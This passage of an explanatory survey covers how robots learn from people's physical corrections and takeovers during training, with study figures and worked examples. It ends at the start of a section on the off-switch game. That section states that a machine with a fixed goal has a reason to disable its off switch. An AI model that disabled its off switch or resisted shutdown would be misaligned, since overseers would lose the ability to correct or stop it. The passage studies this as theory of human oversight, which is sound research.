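If a feature is higher on the intended path than on the planned one, its weight goes up, and if it is lower, its weight goes down. The number α (alpha) sets how far the weights move. The robot then replans the whole trip with the new weights, and repeats the process at the next moment if the person is still pushing. (Much the same rule appears in coactive learning, a method for learning from people's improvements to a system's output.)

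Because the robot changes its weights as well as its path, one push can affect later parts of the trip. In a simulation where the robot was about to carry coffee over a laptop, it avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections. A robot that only bent its path in the direction of each push needed more corrections and more effort from the person.

The method takes shortcuts so that the arm can respond while someone is touching it. For example, the robot keeps a single best guess about the weights instead of a probability for every possible set. Losey and colleagues compared these shortcuts with a fuller calculation in a simulation simple enough to allow both. They measured *regret*, the reward the robot loses compared with the ideal path. When the simulated person behaved as the model assumes, normalised regret was 0.62 with the shortcuts and 0.55 with the fuller calculation.

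Ten people with technical backgrounds then corrected a real arm. In one task the robot failed to keep a cup upright, in another it carried the cup too high, and in a third it passed over a laptop. The researchers chose the right behaviour for each task and showed it to the participants beforehand, so the researchers could measure how close the robot came to it. Each person worked with both a robot that learned from pushes and one that used impedance control.

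Participants used less force and pushed for less time with the learning robot, and the robot came closer to the right behaviour (p < 0.0001 for all three). On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning robot 5.1 for understanding what they wanted and the other robot 1.7. They did not find the learning robot more predictable (4.7 and 4.9). One participant said that after a hard push it would sometimes "fall into another mode".

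Learning from the pushes clearly worked better than ignoring them, but the tasks were easy in that the robot had only one weight to learn in each. It therefore could not learn anything wrong about a second feature from a push.

### When lowering the cup also tilts it

An arm with seven joints is hard to push precisely. Someone who presses down on the robot's hand to lower the cup will often twist the hand a little as well. The robot then computes an intended path in which the cup is both lower and more tilted, and the update changes the weights for height and tilt. The robot learns to carry the cup low, as the person wanted, but it also becomes more likely to tilt it.

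Suppose the robot starts with a weight of 0 for height, so it has no preference about how high it carries the cup, and −0.2 for tilt, so it mildly avoids tilting. Let α be 1. A push lowers the cup by 0.4 and tilts it by 0.1, on scales that make the two features comparable. The height weight becomes −0.4, and the robot now prefers to carry the cup low. But the tilt weight also changes, to −0.1, which halves the penalty for tilting the cup. Two more pushes like this one would raise the tilt weight to +0.1, and the robot would then prefer tilted paths.

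Losey and colleagues call this update *all-at-once* learning. Their alternative, *one-at-a-time* learning, assumes the person means to change only one feature at any moment. The robot finds the feature that changed most and updates only that feature's weight. The table compares the two rules for three pushes, all with the same starting weights.

| Change in height, tilt | What the person meant | Weights after all-at-once (height, tilt) | Weights after one-at-a-time (height, tilt) |
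| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.4, +0.1 | Lower the cup | −0.4, −0.1 | −0.4, −0.2 |
| −0.4, −0.3 | Lower and straighten it | −0.4, −0.5 | −0.4, −0.2 |
| −0.2, +0.3 | Lower the cup | −0.2, +0.1 | 0, +0.1 |

One-at-a-time learning gives the right result for the push that lowers the cup by 0.4 and tilts it by 0.1, because the robot discards the accidental tilt.

If the person meant to straighten the cup as well as lower it, the same rule discards half of the correction. Once the robot carries the cup at about the right height, the next push will mostly change the tilt, and the robot will update the weight for tilt. So the person can still teach both features, but has to push for longer.

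The result is worse in the last row, where the person accidentally changes the tilt more than they intentionally change the height. The one-at-a-time robot learns only from the accidental change. The all-at-once robot makes the same mistake about tilt but also learns something about height.

One-at-a-time learning also gives the chosen feature the full update even when the evidence barely favours it over another. Losey and colleagues derive the method from a model in which the probability of a change grows exponentially with its size in the feature the person meant to change. Taken literally, if a push changes height by 0.4 and tilt by 0.1, the odds that the person meant to change height rather than tilt are e^0.4/e^0.1, or about 1.35 to 1. If the changes are 0.4 and 0.3, the odds are only about 1.1 to 1. The derivation leaves the scale of these odds open, so the exact figures mean little.

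### How the two rules compared

Losey and colleagues first compared the rules in a simulation. The robot had two weights to learn, one for the cup's height above the table and one for its distance from the person, and only the height weight was wrong at the start. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, both rules gave the same result. The next simulated person was noisy and tended to drag the cup toward their own body while lowering it. This person had to correct the all-at-once robot during 5.24 time steps on average, and the one-at-a-time robot during 3.56, about a third fewer. Much of the extra correction undid what the all-at-once robot had learned by accident.

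This simulation suits one-at-a-time learning because the error consistently affected a feature that was already right. Results with real people were more mixed. Twelve participants, eleven of them with technical backgrounds, corrected a real arm that tracked both the height and the tilt of the cup. In one task only the height weight was wrong, and in the other both weights were. The researchers told participants which rule the robot was using and how it worked, but not how to push.

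| Measure at the end of the task | Only height wrong | Height and tilt wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match between learned and true weights | No significant difference | One-at-a-time better |
| Tilt on the path the robot would now plan | One-at-a-time better | One-at-a-time better |
| Height on the path the robot would now plan | All-at-once better | One-at-a-time better |

The rule did best when two features needed correcting, even though it was built for single changes. Losey and colleagues suggest that it helps most when the teaching is complicated, and the record of the weights over time supports this. When both weights were wrong, the all-at-once robot's estimate got worse partway through the task. The researchers attribute this to participants accidentally teaching it the wrong thing and then having to undo it. A push to fix the height can spoil what the robot has just learned about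 tilt, and the next push, to fix the tilt, can spoil what it has learned about height.

When only the height was wrong, one-at-a-time learning protected the tilt weight but produced a poorer estimate for height. This may be because, as in the last row of the worked example, the one-at-a-time robot learns nothing about height when a push happens to change the tilt more than the height, while the all-at-once robot still learns something. The study did not test this explanation.

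One-at-a-time learning led to fewer updates in the wrong direction in both tasks, and participants reported less need to undo what the robot had learned. But it made no significant difference to how hard or how long people pushed, although it had saved effort in the simulation. The paths the robots followed during the tasks were also about equally good overall. Participants who knew that the robot would ignore all but the largest change may have pushed differently, so people who don't know the rule might get different results.

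### Corrections the robot has no feature for

Both rules assume that the robot has a feature for whatever the person wants to change. Suppose someone straightens a tilted cup, but height is the only feature the robot can adjust. The push will probably raise or lower the cup a little, and the robot will learn from that change as if the person had meant it. One-at-a-time learning cannot help, because the robot has only one feature to choose from.

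In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) describe a robot that estimates how well the reward functions it can represent explain a push. It learns less from the push if none of them explains it well.

The method uses β, the parameter in the noisily rational model for how reliably people choose good options. Designers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it from the person's behaviour. The estimate is high if some set of weights makes a push look sensible, and low if none does. When it is low, the robot should not draw conclusions from the push. As the first section explained, the robot can infer only the product of β and reward from behaviour, so the researchers fix the overall size of the weights to make values of β comparable.

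Checking every set of weights takes too long while someone is pushing the arm. The robot therefore compares the actual push, u, with u*, the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

estimated β = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

The number of dimensions in a push, k, is seven for this arm. Suppose λ = 1 and a push has a squared effort of 10. If the person pressed almost straight down, the smallest push that lowers the cup equally far might have a squared effort of 9.5, so the estimate is 7/(2 × 0.5) = 7. If the person pushed mostly sideways and the cup sank only slightly, a squared effort of 2 might have been enough. The estimate is then 7/(2 × 8), or about 0.44, because most of the person's effort went into something the robot has no feature for.

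To find out which values of β count as high or low, the researchers asked 12 people to change one feature of the robot's motion with a single push: the cup's height, its angle or its distance from the person. They computed β twice for the same kind of push, once with the relevant feature on the robot's list and once without it. The estimates were significantly higher when the list included the feature (p = 0.0017). When the feature was missing, the pushes still noticeably changed the features on the list, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned a good deal that people had not meant to teach it.

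From these data, the robot can estimate w, the probability that a new push concerns something it has a feature for. In terms of rewards, the update becomes

θ_new = θ_old + α w ΔΦ

If w is 1, the robot makes the ordinary all-at-once update, and if w is 0, it keeps its old weights. The learner in the first section similarly discounts dismissals of alerts that people may not have read. The robot also estimates β separately for each feature, because people tend to change several by accident. A push straight down lowers a cup efficiently but tilts it inefficiently, so the robot can learn a lot about height and a little about tilt without having to choose only one feature to update.

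Another 12 people tested the method on a real arm. They corrected the cup's height in two tasks and its angle in two others. In each pair, the robot had the relevant feature for one task and lacked it for the other. When it had the feature, estimating β instead of keeping it fixed made no significant difference to regret (p = 0.9991). When it lacked the feature, estimating β reduced regret significantly (p = 0.001), and the weights moved less. Participants noticed less unintended learning, but they did not rate the robot as better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. A person still has to correct the cup by hand when the robot lacks the feature.

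A low β can also have more than one cause. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their robot cannot tell whether it lacks a feature or the person is not behaving as the noisily rational model predicts. For example, 12 people guided the arm through whole trips to show that it should keep the cup close to the table. By the robot's measure, the best path drops straight to the table and stays there, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so their demonstrations looked like poor choices even though the robot had the right feature. The robot found the right answer only after combining evidence from all 12 people.

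The effort penalty is uncertain too. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that people trade effort against precision in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Sixty participants supervised an arm that placed coloured shapes in matching holes, and made more than 1,950 corrections. People who pushed harder placed the shapes more precisely, but the correlation was weak. It was weaker still for a version of the robot that often failed and exaggerated its movements to show where it was heading. A person can therefore waste effort on a push without having any hidden preference.

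The robot makes the opposite mistake when it explains a person's movement by a feature it has, but the real reason is one it lacks. In another of Bobu and colleagues' tests, people moved the cup away from their bodies, which the robot had no feature for. Some of the paths also happened to avoid a laptop, which it did have a feature for. From one such path, the robot concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Its confidence fell when it was given paths from other participants who ignored the laptop, and only varied examples like these can rule out the wrong explanations. A robot with many features will make this mistake more often, because it will nearly always have one that fits.

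Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot with low confidence could stop and ask for clarification. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) proposes a way to use what the person then says. If someone tells a robot not to spill coffee on their laptop, a language model adds the laptop to the robot's features, extends the new feature to other electronics, and removes a feature for a bowl that no longer matters. The person could not have named the laptop by pushing the arm. The argument for using both language and demonstrations is that words are good for naming what matters, while demonstrations are better for working out how much it matters.

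### Several pushes as one message

The methods so far treat each push as a separate piece of evidence. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, describe a case where this fails. Two robot arms carry a full bag of groceries toward the wrong side of a table. Because a person can push only one arm at a time, pushing one toward the correct side squeezes or stretches the bag, and the person then has to push the other arm to restore its shape. A robot that learns from the first push alone will conclude that the person does not care about the bag.

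This side effect differs from an accidental tilt because the person knows that the push will deform the bag but has no better option. One-at-a-time learning would ignore the bag if its shape changed less than the arm's direction, but would learn the wrong thing if its shape changed more. The person's next move is a better clue, since someone who did not care about the bag would have less reason to restore its shape.

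Li and colleagues therefore score a whole series of K pushes together. For each candidate set of weights, the robot computes

D = (discounted sum of the rewards of the paths after each push) − γ × (total squared effort)

The discount gives less weight to earlier paths, and γ (gamma) sets how heavily effort is penalized. The robot then compares D with D*, the highest score possible with K pushes if those weights were the true ones. The probability of the series is roughly exp(D − D*). If the person cares about both the destination and the bag, squeezing the bag slightly and then restoring it may be close to the best possible, so D is close to D*. If only the destination matters, some of the effort of restoring the bag was wasted, and D falls further below D*.

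Finding D* is slow because the robot has to search over the timing as well as the force of every push. It does this search before the task begins and stores the answers, so it can update its beliefs quickly once the person starts pushing.

Nine people tested the method on two real arms, with five attempts each. The robot had to pick the right reward function from three candidates. It succeeded in 82% of attempts when it treated the pushes as a sequence, and in 31% when it treated them separately, which is no better than guessing. A third version, which used only the final path after all the pushes, succeeded in 53%. In a browser simulation with 15 other participants, the final path was about as informative as the sequence when there was one robot. With two robots it was much less informative, because people could not fix everything and the final path still contained some accidental changes.

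The gap between 82% and 31% is large, but the test favoured the method. The researchers designed the task so that the pushes would depend on each other, and the robot had to consider only three possibilities. A household robot would have to consider many more and compute D* for each.

Even within a single push, a robot can lose information by comparing whole paths. The update rule from Berkeley and Rice adds up each feature over the entire trip, which hides where the change happened. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, compared methods on 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm. Two methods assume only that the corrected movement is better than the original, not that it is ideal. One compares the old and new paths by their average value, and the other compares them at 30 matching points.

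Wang measured the error in the robot's belief about where the person wanted the object to go, where 0 is perfect. With a small neural network as the value function, the average over the path gave an error of 0.70 and the comparison at 30 points gave 0.07. A simple weighted sum of features, the form that Losey and colleagues used, did much worse, at 1.70 and 1.57 respectively. The networks learned from examples in which the true destination was known, and no robot has yet used the results to change its behaviour. Still, the size of the gap between the two models suggests that part of the confusion in learning from pushes comes from the robot's simple reward model and not from clumsy people.

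### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Even a careful push leaves some ambiguity. If a laptop and a cup stand side by side, dragging the arm 20 centimetres away from one also takes it away from the other, so the robot cannot determine from this movement which object the person was worried about. The push also lengthens the path and changes the arm's posture.

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, October 2026) proposes that people move objects in the scene instead of pushing the arm. The robot replays the same motion while the person moves objects until the motion becomes acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, the robot's distance from the laptop changes, but its distance from the cup, its speed and its posture stay the same. People can also move objects to express preferences that no push can, such as keeping a cup away from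 a laptop when the robot is holding neither.

The method builds on an earlier one for teaching a robot a new feature. In the earlier method, a person guides the arm from a place where the feature is strong, such as directly above a laptop, to a place where it is weak, and a neural network learns a score for the feature that falls along that path. Ngui and colleagues let the person move the object instead of the arm, in a virtual scene where a bad position can't break anything. The main version of their network receives each object's type, its position relative to the robot's hand, and attributes such as whether it is open or fragile.

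One test used a laptop that the robot should avoid and a cup next to it that did not matter. When the examples were movements of the arm, all the networks learned to avoid the area where the laptop and the cup had first stood, rather than the laptop itself. When the examples were movements of the laptop, the main version learned a feature close to the right one. Two other versions, which had to work out the relations between objects for themselves, learned to avoid too wide an area. The earlier method did not connect the feature with the laptop at all.

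In another test, the preference was to avoid the laptop only when the arm carried an open cup. The researchers moved the arm with an open cup to show what to avoid, and with a closed cup to show that there was nothing to avoid. The two versions that had done less well in the earlier laptop test did best here, with almost no error for the closed cup, so no version handled both problems well.

The researchers generated all these examples themselves and have not yet tested the method with other people, whose edits may be less tidy. An edit may also have more than one explanation, although Ngui and colleagues argue that the object that moved is the only possible one. Moving a laptop away from the robot may also move it closer to the edge of the table or farther from the cup. Someone might also move the laptop because it is easier to move than a heavy vase, or because they want to use it. Editing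 the scene removes the confusion between the robot's own movement and the objects around it, but people can still change more than they meant to.

A robot could also reduce the confusion by telling people which features its demonstrations leave unclear. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out that learning methods usually treat a feature as unimportant if it varies between demonstrations. With the cup, a person who thinks only about height may leave the tilt to chance, and the robot would then treat any tilt as acceptable. Under the proposed method, the robot identifies the unclear features, names them in plain language, and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with a real arm, people who received these explanations gave more informative demonstrations than people who had no guidance or only watched the robot move. They varied the features the robot had asked about in ways that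 showed how those features should affect its behaviour.

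## Taking over from a robot in training: when people step in and how well they act

Someone who pushes a robot arm adjusts one movement and lets the robot carry on. A supervisor can also take full control, get the robot through the difficult part and hand control back. Engineers use such takeovers to teach robots whole tasks, often without writing down any features or rewards. The log records when the person stepped in and what they did next, and researchers disagree about what they can infer from each about the person's intent.

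### How training by takeover works

The robot starts with a mediocre *policy*, a rule that picks an action for each situation. It attempts the task while a person watches, ready to take over with a joystick or a similar device. At every time step, a log records the situation, the robot's action and, during a takeover, the person's action. The robot then retrains on the log and tries again.

Correcting a robot while it trains avoids a weakness of plain imitation. A robot that copies recorded demonstrations makes small errors, which carry it into situations the recordings don't cover, where it makes larger errors. In DAgger, a method from 2011, an expert gives the right action for every situation the robot reaches. That is hard to do for a moving car, so in a later variant, HG-DAgger, the expert chooses when to take over and the robot learns to copy what the expert does.

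### What the algorithms assume

HG-DAgger treats a takeover as an expert demonstration and does not use the rest of the log. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, also copy the person's actions but give them extra weight. They observed that people tend to take over when a robot has trouble entering a tight spot, such as a narrow opening, and give back control once it is through. Such a takeover shows both where the task is hard and how to get past that part.

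Copying a person's actions works badly if the person acts badly. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a crash has recognised a mistake, but slamming on the brakes is the wrong thing for the car to learn. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore learns from when people take over. It gives a reward of −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to every other step, so the robot learns to avoid being interrupted. Reinforcement learning passes the penalty back to earlier steps at a discount. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, the step before the penalised one has a value of −0.9, and the one before that −0.81.

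This method requires people to step in more often when the robot acts badly, but they don't have to act well themselves. Luo and colleagues tested it on a simulated walking robot with a simulated supervisor. The supervisor walked poorly, scoring about 20 on a scale where a good walker scores 100. The robot reached 103 when the supervisor stepped in at bad actions, and 19 when it stepped in at random. HG-DAgger, which copied the supervisor, reached 12. In a test with a real robot arm and a human supervisor, the method took about 20 minutes to learn to fit a peg into a tight hole every time.

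Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, also use the times when nobody steps in. They assume that a supervisor leaves the robot alone while its driving is good enough and takes over as soon as it isn't. Their learner estimates a cost for each action in each situation. The cost of the robot's actions must be below a threshold while it drives undisturbed and above it during the last stretch before a takeover. During the takeover, the person's action must have a lower cost than any alternative.

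They tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car and treated the last 15 steps before each takeover, about three metres of planned driving, as bad. The car needed 311 steps of human driving before it could get round a sharp corner without collisions, compared with 223 for HG-DAgger. But HG-DAgger's final policy steered about 60% more jerkily. It had learned mostly from emergency recoveries, whereas the other car had also learned ordinary driving from the stretches when nobody intervened.

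Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision to step in. The person compares what they would do with what they expect the robot to do, and takes over if the difference is worth the effort:

P(takeover) = Φ(value of own action − expected value of robot's action − c)

The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, turns any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 84%. The constant c stands for the effort of taking over. Suppose a robot arm is moving toward a glass jar, the person thinks it has a 30% chance of breaking the jar, and a broken jar has a value of −10. The robot's expected value is −3 and the person's own safe action is worth 0, so with c = 2 the probability of a takeover is Φ(3 − 2), or 84%. If the jar is plastic and knocking it over has a value of −1, the probability is Φ(0.3 − 2), or about 4%.

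The expected value depends on the person's mental model of the robot, because the person has to decide before seeing the robot's next action. The learner trains one neural network to represent this mental model and another for the policy. Ten people tested the method on a real robot arm that had to put a block through a matching hole. The method predicted their takeovers better than an ordinary neural network or always predicting that nobody would step in.

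| Method | Steps just before a takeover | The person's actions | Steps without a takeover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HG-DAgger | Ignored | Copied | Ignored |
| Luo and colleagues | Last step penalised | Used as data, not as a model | No penalty |
| Spencer and colleagues | Last stretch counted as bad | Copied | Counted as good enough |
| Korkmaz and Bıyık | Silence until the takeover counts as mild approval | Copied | Robot not expected to do much worse than the person |

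### What eight supervisors did

Most tests of these methods use simulated supervisors, which behave as their designers assume people do. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) compared those assumptions with how real people behaved. Eight participants, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 time steps, and people were in control for about 40,000 of those steps.

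To judge the actions, the researchers first trained a reference policy for each task and a value function that estimates how close the robot is to success. Success is worth 1, and each remaining step multiplies the value by 0.99, so the value is about 0.61 when the robot is 50 steps from success.

According to the value function, the robot's actions were about as good when people took over as at other times. But for every participant and every task, takeovers tended to follow a stretch in which the value had stopped rising or had fallen. A penalty on the last step before a takeover therefore often applies to an action no worse than the rest, although discounting shifts part of the penalty to earlier steps. Spencer and colleagues instead count a whole stretch as bad, which fits this behaviour better.

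The result is compatible with Korkmaz and Bıyık's proposal that people weigh the drawbacks and benefits of taking over. Someone who has watched an arm fumble for several seconds will expect more fumbling, so the expected value of its next action falls and a takeover becomes worthwhile. But the result contradicts their assumption that only the current situation matters, which they acknowledge as a limitation. They suggest that people may wait for the robot to fail in a way it can recover from before taking control.

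People's actions during takeovers were also poor. The researchers scored each action by dividing the number of steps to success after taking it by the number after the best action. The reference policy scores 1 by construction. Full demonstrations by people averaged 1.91, and takeovers averaged 3.16. About 83% of takeovers made slower progress than an expert would have, and 30% left the robot further from success than before. Takeovers start where the robot got into trouble, which may be an awkward position, and participants had to steer with a desktop controller while watching two camera views.

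The finished policies often preferred different actions from the ones people had shown, and the value function rated the policies' actions higher. Both the people and the policies succeeded most of the time, so the researchers think they had found different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. A robot that had to copy every takeover would be trained toward both solutions at once.

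### How far to trust these findings

All of these results depend on the trained value function, and "progress" means progress by its estimate, which participants never saw. The estimate is also less reliable for judging single actions, because one wasted step lowers the value by only 1%. Nine wasted steps in a row are much easier to detect, so part of the contrast between single actions and recent progress may come from the measurement.

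The score of 3.16 is suspicious for a similar reason. One clumsy movement should rarely triple the time to success, unless the robot is almost finished or drops something. The average may reflect a few extreme cases, or errors in the value function for situations that the reference policy never visits. If people grasped from the left and the reference policy had learned to grasp from the right, the function could have given good actions low scores because they were unfamiliar.

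The study's instructions may have encouraged its main result. According to the description of the procedure, participants intervened when they judged the robot "unsuccessful or making insufficient progress". If the instructions used similar words, participants may have watched for stalled progress because they were told to. The sample was also small and unusual, with only eight operators, all experienced.

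### Predicting takeovers from progress

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned the finding into a simple model of when people step in:

P(takeover) = α if V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise

V is the value function, and α is larger than β. The best fit used a lookback of k = 9 steps and a threshold δ of −0.158, so the value had to fall by about 0.16 within nine steps. A robot that stood still would show no change in value, so the fitted model responds more to setbacks, such as a dropped object, than to stalls.

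On held-out data, the model caught 61% of takeovers, but only 17.5% of its takeover predictions were right. A model based on single bad actions caught 45%, with 11% of its predictions right, and random guessing at the true takeover rate scored about 8% on both measures. Recent progress predicts takeovers better than the current action does, but most of what makes a person step in at a particular moment remains unexplained.

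The researchers mainly use the model to test learning algorithms without recruiting people. Four participants supervised six algorithms on two simulated tasks, and the researchers ranked the algorithms by final success. Simulated supervisors that followed the progress model produced the same ranking, while the two other models did not. Six algorithms can be ranked in 720 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck alone. But two of the six were versions of the researchers' own method, and two others barely learned anything in the time allowed, so few of the comparisons were close enough to be hard to predict. With only four supervisors, the human ranking could also change if the study were repeated.

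### Takeovers as hints

The same paper's learning method, also called Q-OIL, uses a takeover as a hint about what to try. Each step under human control earns a small bonus, typically 0.025, on top of the reward for completing the task. The robot explores actions like the person's but drops them if they don't lead to success. It also copies the person's actions a little.

A bonus can backfire because reinforcement learning credits earlier steps for later rewards. If a robot blunders and a person then controls it for 20 steps, the bonuses add up to about 0.46 after discounting, nearly half the reward for finishing the task. The robot could learn that the blunder was a good move because it led to those bonuses.

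Q-OIL prevents this with two value estimates. The task estimate counts only real success:

task value = task reward + 0.99 × task value of the next step

The optimistic estimate adds the bonus for the current step, but uses the task estimate for everything that follows:

optimistic value = task reward + bonus + 0.99 × task value of the next step

The robot uses the optimistic estimate to choose actions. Each of the person's 20 actions gets a bonus of 0.025, and the blunder gets none. When the researchers used a single estimate instead, performance fell as they raised the bonus. As the robot improves, people take over less often, so the bonus has less influence.

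On three tasks with a real arm and one supervisor, Q-OIL succeeded 10 to 50 percentage points more often than the alternatives. In a harder task, two arms had to put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack. Q-OIL succeeded in half of 30 attempts, and a similar method without the bonus never did. But in simulations with a perfect supervisor, HG-DAgger was competitive, so treating takeovers as demonstrations is reasonable when the person is an expert at the controls.

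### Before and after the takeover

Researchers at Yale studied the timing of corrections in a much larger group, the 120 people who supervised the shape-placing arm from the previous section. The researchers deliberately gave the robot some wrong or slightly misplaced targets.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, used the data to test whether the timing of a correction helps identify where the person wants the shape to go. Their model learns when people tend to step in, given the robot's planned path and the true goal. For a new correction, it calculates how likely a person with each possible goal would be to step in at that moment. Combining this with where the person grabbed the arm and which way they first moved it gave a better estimate of the goal than either the timing or the movement information alone. The advantage disappeared when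 the data included corrections from the last tenth of the path. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go, because people usually released the arm very close to the goal.

Their model predicted the timing of corrections better when it used several features of the robot's motion over time than when it used only path efficiency. This supports the finding that people respond to the robot's history. However, removing the distance to the goal improved predictions, which is surprising if people step in when progress stalls. But the two robots failed in different ways. The arm at Yale followed smooth, planned paths and seldom got stuck, so its mistakes were in where it was heading. A model of takeovers fitted to one kind of failure may not work for another.

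In the study of 876 of these corrections, Wang did not only compare matching points on the corrected and planned paths, but also drew comparisons from the robot's behaviour before the takeover. There, each moment should beat the next, on the assumption that the person becomes steadily less satisfied until they step in. For both kinds of comparison, the probability that a person prefers situation A to situation B is Φ((V(A) − V(B)) / 0.1), where V is the value function that the learner is trying to find. (An alternative, in which satisfaction rises to a peak and then falls, did slightly worse.)

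The corrected path is better evidence of the goal than the robot's earlier behaviour because it leads to the goal. If someone moves a shape from the blue hole to the red one, nearly every point on the new path is closer to the red hole than the matching point on the old path, and few other goals fit all these comparisons. The earlier behaviour shows only that things were getting worse, which is true for many possible goals. In tests within separate parts of the path, the error in the inferred goal was 0.07 with comparisons from after the takeover and 0.16 with those from before it. When Wang pooled the data, neither type of comparison did significantly worse than a model that combined the two, so the advantage is modest.

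Comparisons from before the takeover were better at predicting how long it would be until the person stepped in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.18. Part of this advantage comes from the method itself. A value function that has learned to fall at every step until a takeover works like a countdown, so it can predict the timing whether or not people's satisfaction falls steadily. The test also covered only runs that ended in a correction. It shows that the model can estimate when a person will step in, given that they will, but not whether a silent supervisor is about to step in.

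### How far a takeover reaches

If a driver takes the wheel because the car is drifting toward a barrier, the car's steering was probably wrong a moment earlier and would have been wrong a moment later. A learner that uses only the instant of the takeover wastes this information, but one that also treats actions too long before or after it as mistakes will label some good actions as bad.

Cai, Peng and Zhou's *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) describes a system that predicts where a simulated car will be over the next second if it keeps doing the same thing, and shows the supervisor that path as a row of dots. If the supervisor takes over, the system assumes that they would prefer their own action to the car's in both the current situation and the next L predicted situations. With L = 4, a single moment of human steering produces comparisons for four situations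 that the car never reached.

The right value of L is a compromise. Suppose the driver swerves left to avoid a parked van. Two steps further along the predicted path, swerving left is probably still right. Ten steps along, the car might already have hit the van, or might need to steer back to the right. Cai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the gap between the learned policy and the person's has an upper bound of order

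√(training error + label error) + coverage error

Label error measures how far the assumed preferences differ from what the person would really do, and it grows with L. Coverage error measures how poorly the training data match the situations the car gets into, and it shrinks as L grows. In the driving task, success peaked at L = 4, or 0.4 seconds. The experiments with a simulated arm that had to place a ring over a peg used L = 6.

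With a real person supervising, the forward method completed 76% of test drives after 10,000 training steps, compared with 46% for the best alternative. The method of Spencer and colleagues, which extends a takeover to earlier situations, completed 1%. It had worked well on the model car with an expert instructed to step in as consistently as possible, so a less consistent supervisor or the harder driving could explain the failure. The forward method also makes a strong assumption, that the person always knows and performs the best action, and nobody has yet tested the method outside simulation. If takeovers are as clumsy as those in the study of eight supervisors, extending one to four more situations also repeats its mistakes.

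### What silence is worth

During most of a training run, the supervisor does not intervene. Several methods treat this as approval, and some copy the robot's actions from these periods as if a person had demonstrated them. Whether that is sensible depends on whether the supervisor would have stepped in if the robot had been acting badly.

The arithmetic is the same as for unread drug warnings in the first section, with silence replacing the habitual click. Suppose a watchful supervisor takes over 90% of the time when the robot is doing badly and 5% of the time when it is doing well. Silence, meaning no takeover, then favours "doing well" by 9.5 to 1. If the supervisor looks at the robot only one fifth of the time, that ratio falls to 1.2 to 1, while a takeover still favours "doing badly" by 18 to 1.

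Silence is weaker evidence when the supervisor tolerates some mistakes, even if they never look away. In the example of the two jars, suppose one person expects the robot to miss the jar and another thinks it has a 30% chance of hitting it. The first person is about 6 times as likely as the second to stay silent if the jar is glass, but only 1.02 times as likely if it is plastic. A learner should therefore take silence seriously where a mistake would be serious and easy to prevent, and almost ignore it elsewhere. Tolerance can also change with the supervisor's impression of the robot. According to Wang and colleagues, an earlier study of the same 120 people found that they stepped in sooner, sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent.

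Slow or patient supervisors create a different problem, because they step in only after a failure has begun. The Yale data set contains 3,585 corrections, but only 876 met the later study's requirement that they begin in the first 90% of the planned path. Most of the rest probably came at the end, although the robot may have been heading for the wrong place for some time. A learner that treated every uncorrected step as good would treat most of a path to the wrong hole as good.

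The progress model's scores give a rough idea of how informative silence was in practice. They imply that the eight supervisors were taking over at 17.5% of the moments when the model predicted a takeover, and at about 5% of other moments. If the model's prediction stands for real trouble, a takeover is nearly 4 times as likely when there is trouble as when there isn't, while a single silent step is less than 1.2 times as likely when there is no trouble as when there is. A long silence is stronger evidence than a single silent step, but not in proportion to its length, because someone who has looked away usually keeps looking away for a while.

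Designers can make silence more informative. The dots that show a car's predicted path help, because a supervisor who sees them and does nothing has had a chance to object to that path. A learner can also infer less from silence, as Spencer and colleagues do by treating an undisturbed action as good enough instead of best. To measure how much supervisors miss, a trainer can occasionally send the robot toward the wrong target, as the Yale researchers did, and count how often nobody steps in.

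## The off-switch game: how much a fallible veto is worth

The supervisors in the previous section had to notice trouble themselves. A machine can instead announce its next action and wait for a person to allow or forbid it. But people sometimes forbid good actions and allow bad ones, so waiting can do more harm than good.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple model of when a machine has a reason to leave its own off switch working. A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to disable the switch, because it cannot reach the goal once it is switched off.

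### The three moves

In the game, a robot is considering an action that would give a person some reward U. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, which gives U.
- It can switch itself off, which gives 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then allows it, which gives U, or switches the robot off, which gives 0.

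The robot's only goal is to maximise the person's reward, and waiting costs nothing.

A rational person allows the action if U is positive and vetoes it if U is negative. Waiting therefore gives the larger of U and 0, which neither of the other options can beat. If U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better on average, even if the robot is 99% sure the action is good.

This argument requires the person's choice to depend on U. If the person vetoed at random, waiting would just randomize between acting and switching off, and the robot would do at least as well by choosing whichever it expected to be better.

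### What the person's errors cost

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 2 on average (6 − 4). Waiting for a perfect judge yields 6, because the judge stops every bad action. The table shows the results for less reliable judges.

| How the person decides | Value of waiting | Waiting beats acting if |
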